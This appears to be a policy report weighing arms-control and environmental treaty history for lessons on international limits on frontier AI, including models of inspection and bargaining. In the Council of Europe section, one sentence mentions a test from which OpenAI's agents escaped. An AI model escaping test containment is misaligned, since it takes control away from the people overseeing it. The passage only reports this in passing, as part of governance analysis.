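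But the organisation can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. American officials have accused China of a very small test in June 2020, and data from the monitoring network were inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". Russia's foreign ministry says that Russia is keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested, as Noticias LatAm's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) reported. Inspectors could probably have helped to settle the accusation against China, which may now put thirty years of restraint at risk.

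### When governments acted alone

Arms control has come closest to replacing treaties with voluntary promises when governments gave up weapons or tests without waiting for an agreement. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. His advisers had concluded that such weapons were unpredictable in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Canada, Sweden and Britain then stated that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. But governments generally recognised that such declarations could not replace a binding commitment, according to a history of the Biological Weapons Convention on the Federation of American Scientists website.

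Nixon kept his promise to end the American biological weapons programme, but Soviet officials seem not to have believed it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists account of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that Soviet officials thought the American programme had never ended, and that this belief spurred their own. The promise was sincere, but it failed to restrain the United States' main rival because the Soviet Union could not verify it.

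Unilateral steps worked better in 1991. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, American officials feared the Soviet government might lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nuclear artillery shells and other short-range (tactical) nuclear weapons from its ground forces and ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Each side took thousands of weapons out of service in far less time than negotiators would have needed to agree on how to count them.

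Neither government agreed to inspections, however, and that has caused trouble since. Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

Moratoria on nuclear testing have collapsed once and held once. The three governments that stopped testing in 1958 kept their promise for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States under Kennedy followed within weeks, and Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The moratoria of the 1990s have lasted much longer, but a signed treaty and a monitoring network have supported them for most of that time.

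These cases don't transfer easily to AI companies. Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that cost money to keep and that their own military had come to value less. A developer that holds back a frontier model gives up income and may lose customers to a competitor. A government's promise can also cover its whole territory. When the United States stopped testing, every American weapons laboratory had to stop, but Anthropic can't bind OpenAI. Rival governments could also check many of each other's promises with satellites, seismographs and spies, whereas the public has few ways to see what happens inside a developer. The comparison with Nixon works better for things companies have little wish to sell, such as help with making a biological weapon.

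### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START limited the American and Russian governments to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Putin later offered to respect the limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) points out that his offer did not include verification. Trump called it a good idea but let the treaty lapse without a formal reply. Six days later, Liang reports, the Russian foreign minister pledged unilaterally that his country would stay within the limits, but only as long as the United States did.

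Trump wants China to join any new nuclear arms agreement. The Chinese government refuses because its arsenal, at more than 600 warheads, is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that negotiations still had not begun.

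The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, which ended on 22 May. It was the third failure in a row. The president of the conference repeatedly cut the draft to find a text everyone could accept, but a dispute over Iran blocked it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). One passage he removed was about keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

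The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force for its 191 members and has a better record than its review conferences. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but as of 2026 nine do. American promises to defend allies and the difficulty of making a bomb kept some other countries from building one, but without the treaty and its inspectors, few governments would have been as confident that their neighbours were not doing so.

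Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can rebuild the old system of treaties between two superpowers now that there are three leading nuclear states. It sees more promise in agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces. Its researchers argue that the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle than people think, because armed forces take years to adopt a new technology, which would give an agreement time to catch up. That is plausible for missile commands, but frontier developers adopt their own models much faster, and even Anthropic's new waiting period is only 14 days.

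## The record of treaties on other technologies and on AI

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, and only a small share of them limit weapons. A team led from York University in Canada spent ten years gathering evidence on whether treaties of all kinds work, and published its findings in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022).

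The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects with statistics, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, a summary written by Hoffman. Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

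The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour, migration and human rights ratings. To compare them, the researchers divided each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, to get a Z-statistic. They then pooled the results within each of six subjects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effect. The researchers found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security.

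Some treaties may have done harm. Studies have linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, because little happens to them if they break the terms.

The researchers also tested four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement made a measurable difference, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. The researchers defined enforcement as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. The leaders who called for an AI institution in September 2026 did not ask for it to have penalties. If the result holds for AI, the institution would probably achieve little until its members gave it penalties.

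### How far to trust the finding

A Z-statistic shows how sure researchers can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. A treaty that cut pollution by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, would have a Z-statistic of 4. One that cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points, would have a Z-statistic of only 2. The pooled results therefore can't show which treaties did the most good, and finding no effect for a whole subject doesn't mean that every treaty on it failed. The 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, for instance, don't fit easily into a statistical comparison of members with non-members.

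A treaty's effect is also hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. If those that join would have behaved well anyway, the treaty looks more effective than it is. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, acknowledge this bias but argue that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still hold them to their promise later. The result on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

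Hoffman's team found larger effects when a study measured them from a treaty's signing, smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this means that negotiating and signing may change governments' conduct more than the legal duty does. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change their conduct, in which case the treaty deserves less credit.

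Studies of single treaties can deal with some of these problems. Isaksen (2020), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, examined three protocols on air pollution that mostly European governments signed between 1985 and 1991. For each country that ratified, she built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries whose emissions had previously followed much the same path. Ten years later, emissions of the three kinds of pollutant were between 18% and 22% lower in the ratifying countries than in their synthetic controls. The protocols had no serious penalties, so a treaty can work without them. But much of the acid rain fell on the countries that produced the pollution, which gave them a reason to cut it even without a treaty.

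Together, these studies justify low expectations of a treaty that has no penalties and asks governments to act against their own interests. They provide much less evidence about a treaty with penalties, or one whose members would gain by complying, and the best-known success had both penalties and members who gained.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments acted at home first. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. Other propellants were cheap, and many American consumers had already stopped buying sprays. World CFC production dipped, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

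In 1975 the American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, voluntarily pledged in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that their effect on the ozone layer endangered health. For the next decade it opposed further regulation, and it cut back its search for substitutes once new American rules began to look unlikely.

The industry changed its position in September 1986, when an American association of CFC producers and users said that it could support international limits. Its members feared that the United States would otherwise restrict CFCs on its own and leave foreign competitors free to sell them. In March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told senators that the evidence did not yet justify drastic cuts. Later that month, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs, nearly 13 years after its pledge and six months after governments had signed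 a treaty.

Governments began formal talks on protecting the ozone layer in 1982. They could not agree on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them only to research, data exchange and further cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Negotiations on limits started in December 1986 and ended with the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic loss.

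Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% and, by the end of the 1990s, by half. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, and it did so on 1 January 1989. This condition brought in the main users without naming them. Negotiators could write a similar condition for frontier AI, based on each country's share of computing power, but the American share is so large that the United States would still have a veto.

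Members also had to stop importing CFCs, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty. The more countries joined, the more customers an outsider would lose. In 1990 the rich members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol's original limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but members could tighten them easily. They can vote to speed up cuts in a listed chemical, and the new timetable binds every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify. In 1990 members agreed to end most use of the listed CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996. A treaty on frontier AI could work the same way, letting members lower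 a compute threshold by vote but requiring them to ratify any new kind of restriction.

By 2022 members had phased out almost 99% of the chemicals on the list, and a UN-backed scientific assessment expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. One serious violation came to light in 2018, when air samples showed that somebody was producing a banned CFC again. Scientists traced much of the gas to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

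Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes sceptics' frequent claim that the Montreal Protocol was easy to agree because companies already had substitutes for CFCs. She compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. The 2021 version of the paper reports that after governments signed the protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. The first limits were modest, but they were binding, which gave companies a reason to invest in alternatives.

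### What frontier AI shares with CFCs

A few companies build frontier AI, and some of their leaders want rules that also bind their foreign competitors, as American CFC producers did before the Montreal Protocol. Members of an AI treaty could mirror the Protocol's trade measures by refusing to sell advanced chips to non-members. American states have also passed their first frontier AI laws before any treaty exists, much as the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans before the Protocol.

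The differences between CFCs and AI matter more than the similarities. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country did the same, mainly because it would prevent skin cancers. The United States therefore had little to fear from going first and less reason to worry about cheating. CFCs had some military uses, but nobody expected a lead in making them to decide a war. With AI, the American and Chinese governments both fear that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead.

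Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, but the abilities people want from a frontier model can also make it dangerous. Dugoua's findings give some reason to hope that a binding limit would push companies to find safer ways of building AI. However, chemists could measure how much ozone a new gas would destroy before anyone sold it, while testers still can't certify that a model is safe.

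Cheating on an AI treaty would also be harder to detect. CFCs from a secret factory mix into the air, where scientists in another country can measure them, but a secret training run leaves no such trace for outsiders to sample.

### A ban on landmines without the largest powers

In 1996, governments working by consensus in Geneva tightened the rules on landmines but would not ban those designed to injure people. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere and sign it by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 14 months later, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Convention. It took effect in March 1999. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. China, Russia and India also stayed out.

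Members of the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Some countries outside the convention also stopped exporting mines, probably because the ban had made the trade harder to defend.

But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. About 160 states remain. The leaders of Estonia, Finland and Latvia were among those who called for control of frontier AI that September, so even governments that favour international rules may leave a treaty when a dangerous neighbour is outside it.

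Governments that want a treaty on frontier AI could copy the Canadian method and go ahead without the United States and China. Such a treaty would at first do less than the mine ban, which reduced the number of mines even without Russia because each member destroyed its own. Countries such as Norway and Kenya have no frontier models to give up. They would contribute mainly by setting common conditions for selling AI in their markets, and those conditions would matter much more to American companies if the EU took part.

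### A pandemic treaty without its central bargain

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) members, adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not take part in the vote. Governments left the hardest part of the agreement for an annex. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until they finish that annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

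Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for a fair share of the vaccines and medicines that companies developed from them. Under the main text, manufacturers that take part would set aside 20% of what they produce in a pandemic for the WHO, half of it as a donation. But the contracts committing them to this are still in dispute. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic data, while poorer ones object that nobody could then hold a company to its obligations.

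Negotiators of the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement missed their first deadline in May 2026. In September they were still discussing the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, and some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), written for the Third World Network, a group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries. After another round in November, governments said they would finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

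A treaty on frontier AI could run into the same dispute. Countries without developers would be asked to accept rules, and perhaps inspections, that mostly protect other countries' technology. They would reasonably want something in return, such as access to the models or a share of the income. Drafters could leave that question to an annex so that the treaty is signed quickly, but the pandemic talks show that agreeing on the annex can then take a long time.

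### Plastics and the dispute over production

In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution and gave themselves two years. They missed that deadline in Busan, South Korea, at the end of 2024, and again failed to agree on a treaty in Geneva in August 2025. The chair resigned, and a one-day session in February 2026 dealt only with electing officers, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*.

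The main dispute in the UN plastics treaty talks is whether to limit plastic production or only manage waste better. Governments also disagree over whether the treaty should set binding global rules or let each country choose voluntary measures, according to The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*. Countries that export oil and petrochemicals would lose sales under a production limit. CFC producers found it much easier to switch to supporting limits because they could expect to sell the substitutes.

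Heads of delegation negotiating the global plastics treaty met informally in Bangkok in late September 2026, and Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reported that the organisers excluded journalists and campaigners. Formal talks resume in March 2027, by which time governments will have spent five years on a treaty they meant to finish in two. The new chair thinks a deal is possible at that session, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Jendrischik (2026), in *Plastikabkommen*, writes that the cap on production was still in dispute in late November.

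### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

States have made one binding treaty on AI and are working on several other agreements, but none yet limits how a company trains a frontier model.

| Agreement or forum | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | Signed by the EU, the United States and others; ratification under way |
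| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | Both established; neither can make rules |
| AI summit declarations | Political commitments | Four summits since 2023 |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Not yet decided | Two more years to draft an instrument |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Its members negotiated the convention over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

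The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. According to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, the European Parliament approved the EU's participation by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (May 2026) announced a ratification, but its subheading attributed it to Spain and its text to the EU. It is unclear whether the convention has reached five ratifications. The United States signed it under President Biden, but President Trump has shown no interest in ratifying it.

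Members must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each member may apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks in some other way. That choice helped keep the United States in the negotiations, but it also means a member need not impose any particular rule on OpenAI or Google.

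The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state could use that exception to regulate dangerous tests, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. But the convention sets no limit on training, and it relies on members' reports and meetings rather than penalties, an approach that did poorly in the meta-analysis.

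### The United Nations and the AI summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss the findings. The assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

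Neither body covers military AI or can order a developer to do anything, and the panel is not allowed to recommend particular policies. Its main use would be to help governments agree on facts. Governments signed the first limits on CFCs while the science was still unsettled, but regular scientific assessments later helped them agree on deeper cuts. The AI panel could do the same if American and Chinese officials came to trust it, although its yearly report will often be out of date by the time they read it.

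The summits have produced broader agreement but few obligations. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on common thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. The declaration from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. More than 80 governments endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, but it left safety largely to voluntary action by industry.

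Governments did worse on thresholds than the companies that made promises in Seoul, since most of those companies at least published a safety framework. The summits led to government testing institutes and a regular scientific report on AI safety, both of which would help anyone drafting a treaty. The declarations themselves do not restrict what developers train or release.

### Autonomous weapons

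Since 2014, diplomats have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, a rule that led Canada to take the landmine talks elsewhere.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported that, before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

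The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). António Guterres had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", and governments had indeed never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one.

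A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that some observers now want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention. Such talks would have plenty of support, because 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the UN in October. But the armies most likely to use such weapons would probably stay out, as they did with landmines.

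Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would apply mainly to those weapons and the armed forces that use them. It could stop a member state's army from letting a frontier model choose human targets, and so reduce the developer's military sales. The developer could still train the same model and sell it for other purposes.

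## Why treaties are delayed or never reached

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 and a plastics treaty since 2022, and have finished neither. Such delays are puzzling if an agreement would leave everyone better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, illustrate the puzzle with military spending. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that cut their forces together could keep the same balance of power for much less, yet rivals seldom agree to do so. Seven causes recur, and several can affect the same negotiation.

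### The leader wants to stay ahead

A freeze requires the leading side to give up the gains it expects from extending its lead, and the trailing side to give up its chance of catching up. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for too little in return. Fearon (1998) concludes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that Dulles found the arms race costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first.

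The weaker side worries that limits will make its inferiority permanent. The Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 partly because the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until international controls were working.

Suspicion of a rival's treaty proposal can be reasonable. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes of arms control talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If governments use treaties to gain an advantage, a rival's proposal is some evidence that the rival would benefit from it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) interprets China's call for international AI rules this way, arguing that China is behind in models and hardware and so would gain if everyone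 else slowed down while it sped up. That argument depends on China cheating, because a slowdown that both sides kept to would roughly preserve the American lead.

Unequal limits can satisfy the country that is ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. The ratio made the treaty acceptable to both countries, but many Japanese officers resented it, and Japan eventually left the treaty.

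### Inspectors see too much

An inspector who gets close enough to rule out cheating will also see things unrelated to the treaty, which the inspector's government may use in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspectors who could confirm that the weapons were gone could therefore also have helped his enemies reach him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was still hiding something.

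This problem can rule out every possible deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. This is no longer positive once *p* reaches one third, so the rival will insist on inspections that would catch cheating at least a third of the time.

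Inspections also reveal some of the inspected government's secrets. Suppose the harm from this is 12*p* and the treaty is worth 3 to that government. It will accept inspections only if 12*p* is at most 3, so *p* can't exceed one quarter. The rival needs *p* to be at least one third, so the two governments can't reach a deal, even if both want one and neither plans to cheat.

| | Lowest *p* that deters cheating | Highest *p* the inspected side accepts | Result |
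|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1/3 | 1/4 | No deal |
| Inspections cost half as much (6*p*) | 1/3 | 1/2 | Any level from 1/3 to 1/2 works |
| Original cost, but a cheat who is caught loses 40 | 1/5 | 1/4 | Any level from 1/5 to 1/4 works |
| Inspections cost half as much, but cheating gains 30 | 3/5 | 1/2 | No deal |

The last row shows the case hawks worry about with AI. If a secret lead is valuable enough, even much less intrusive inspections will not produce a deal. The third row is more encouraging because it shows that heavier penalties can partly replace inspections. Satellites also help, since they reveal cheating without anyone entering a factory. With the original numbers, a one-in-twelve chance of detection from satellites alone would be just enough to make a deal possible, because inspectors would need to supply only the remaining quarter.

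Coe and Vaynman found the same problem between the world wars and in the Cold War. British ministers, for instance, feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had. The arms races in the three settings they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Other causes also drove these races, so fear of inspections doesn't explain all of that spending.

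### Permitted and forbidden work look alike

Almost every weapon depends on dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, but some kinds are much harder to control than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, compare these technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they may find more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

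They applied these questions to 24 weapons technologies, a few of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Counting the cases in which governments reached some kind of agreement gives this pattern:

| | Few other uses to expose | Many other uses to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | 2 of 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 | 16 of 16, including warships, though three were only imposed on defeated countries |
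| Military use is hard to recognise | 3 of 6, including nuclear technology | 1 of 5, biotechnology since 1953 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". Only one of its five cases produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The other four are cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and an "agreement" in this count may restrict only a small part of a technology.

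AI is not on their list, but Dodge and Hochberg's description would put it in the dead zone. A model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote that part of their article.)

A cap on training compute restricts civilian and military training alike, so inspectors need not tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s. Governments could have banned all motor vehicles, so inspectors would not have had to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, but the economy would have lost its lorries. A compute cap is likewise easier to check than a ban on military AI, but it does more economic harm because it also restricts civilian training.

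### One state can block the rest

Under a consensus rule, any one participant can block a text. If each of 128 countries were independently 99% likely to accept a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. A government that fears falling behind can also use the rule to stop everyone else. In 2009 and for years afterwards, Pakistan blocked talks on a fissile material treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva because it believed that a halt in production would lock in India's larger stock.

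Governments can change rules that give each country a veto. Under the world trade agreement GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT in 1995, its members reversed the rule, so that a ruling now stands unless they all agree to reject it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that governments would not have accepted that period's deeper cuts in trade barriers without this change. But each country had to agree to give up its veto, so a determined opponent could have kept the old rule for itself by staying out of the WTO.

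### Legislatures can refuse

A legislature may reject a treaty that its own country's diplomats negotiated. In March 1920, the US Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor of the Treaty of Versailles, seven votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve it.

The possibility of rejection also affects what negotiators can offer. Fearon notes that American senators insisted that a ban on all nuclear tests include on-site inspections, which the Soviet government refused. The senators' demand helped rule out a full ban before anyone could sign one.

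A US president could agree to AI limits with China through an executive agreement, which does not need Senate ratification as a treaty does. The 1972 limits on missile launchers needed only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on AI risk, therefore overstated the obstacle when he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty with China is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. But a president who wanted limits to outlast the next election would still need broad support in Congress.

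Some scholars have considered domestic politics the greatest obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have so much influence because the other country usually refuses the inspections that would reassure them. If so, better inspections would also win votes for a treaty, though some senators would oppose any agreement with a rival.

### The technology moves on during the talks

Between 1978 and 1989 American and Soviet negotiators tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. Spacecraft were becoming more manoeuvrable, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Americans refused, saying they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to prove this.

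A compute limit can also go out of date before it binds anyone. A typical arms control treaty takes nearly four years. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a limit set on the first day of talks will be about 15 times too loose by the end of that period. Negotiators can avoid this by agreeing early how to update the limit and choosing the number last.

### A lasting deal is worth holding out for

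Fearon finds that governments can have more trouble reaching an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. They first have to choose among several possible agreements, and a slightly better one that lasts for thirty years may be worth a long wait. Political scientists used to think that expecting a long relationship made cooperation easier, because a cheat would have more to lose, and Fearon accepts that this helps governments keep an agreement once they have one.

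In his model, two governments each hold out for the version they prefer until one gives in. If they don't settle at once, the average wait in years is

*T* = *d* / [*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *d*)]

where *d* is the difference in yearly value between the two versions, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each government loses every year without a deal, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. The yearly benefit they are dividing is 1. In Fearon's example, *d* is 1 and each government loses 5 a year. If they discount the future by 10% a year, the average wait is one year, and they have a 63% chance of settling within that time. At 5%, the average wait rises to two years, and at 2% it rises to five.

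These are the slowest outcomes in the model, which allows only two versions of the deal. Governments that can compromise between the two may settle much sooner. Fearon acknowledges that leaders' patience is hard to measure, so he offers historical illustrations rather than a full test. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, for instance, negotiators made their key concessions in 1967 only when the American government's negotiating authority was about to expire.

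If Fearon is right, governments should find Finke's five-year limit on AI easier to accept than a permanent one, because less depends on its exact terms. A deadline that the negotiators could not extend would also help.

### Quick treaties may ask for little

A long negotiation is not always worse than a short one. By the 1990s many legal scholars and political scientists had concluded that governments generally obey their treaties and rarely need penalties to make them do so. Downs and colleagues disputed this by comparing two school orchestras. One school district cuts rehearsals by three-quarters, yet its orchestra makes no more mistakes than the next district's. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may obey treaties without the threat of penalties because the treaties require little of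 them.

Governments also choose which treaties to attempt. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Governments can gain more by breaking a deeper treaty, so a larger penalty is needed to sustain it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. High compliance without penalties may therefore mean only that governments promised very little.

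Their evidence from arms control is fairly strong for the 1970s. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, because companies were already prepared to cut CFCs. That description fits the first limits better than the later phase-out, which went much further and was backed by trade penalties. The INF Treaty is harder for them to explain, since both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles without any formal penalty for cheating. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the country's earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. That may be true, but it makes their theory difficult to disprove.

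Quick signing and high compliance are therefore weak evidence that an agreement on AI is working. Governments might all sign a treaty within a year and obey it because it only requires them to collect reports that developers already publish. The White House accord may also have added little to what developers were already doing.

### What has ended past delays

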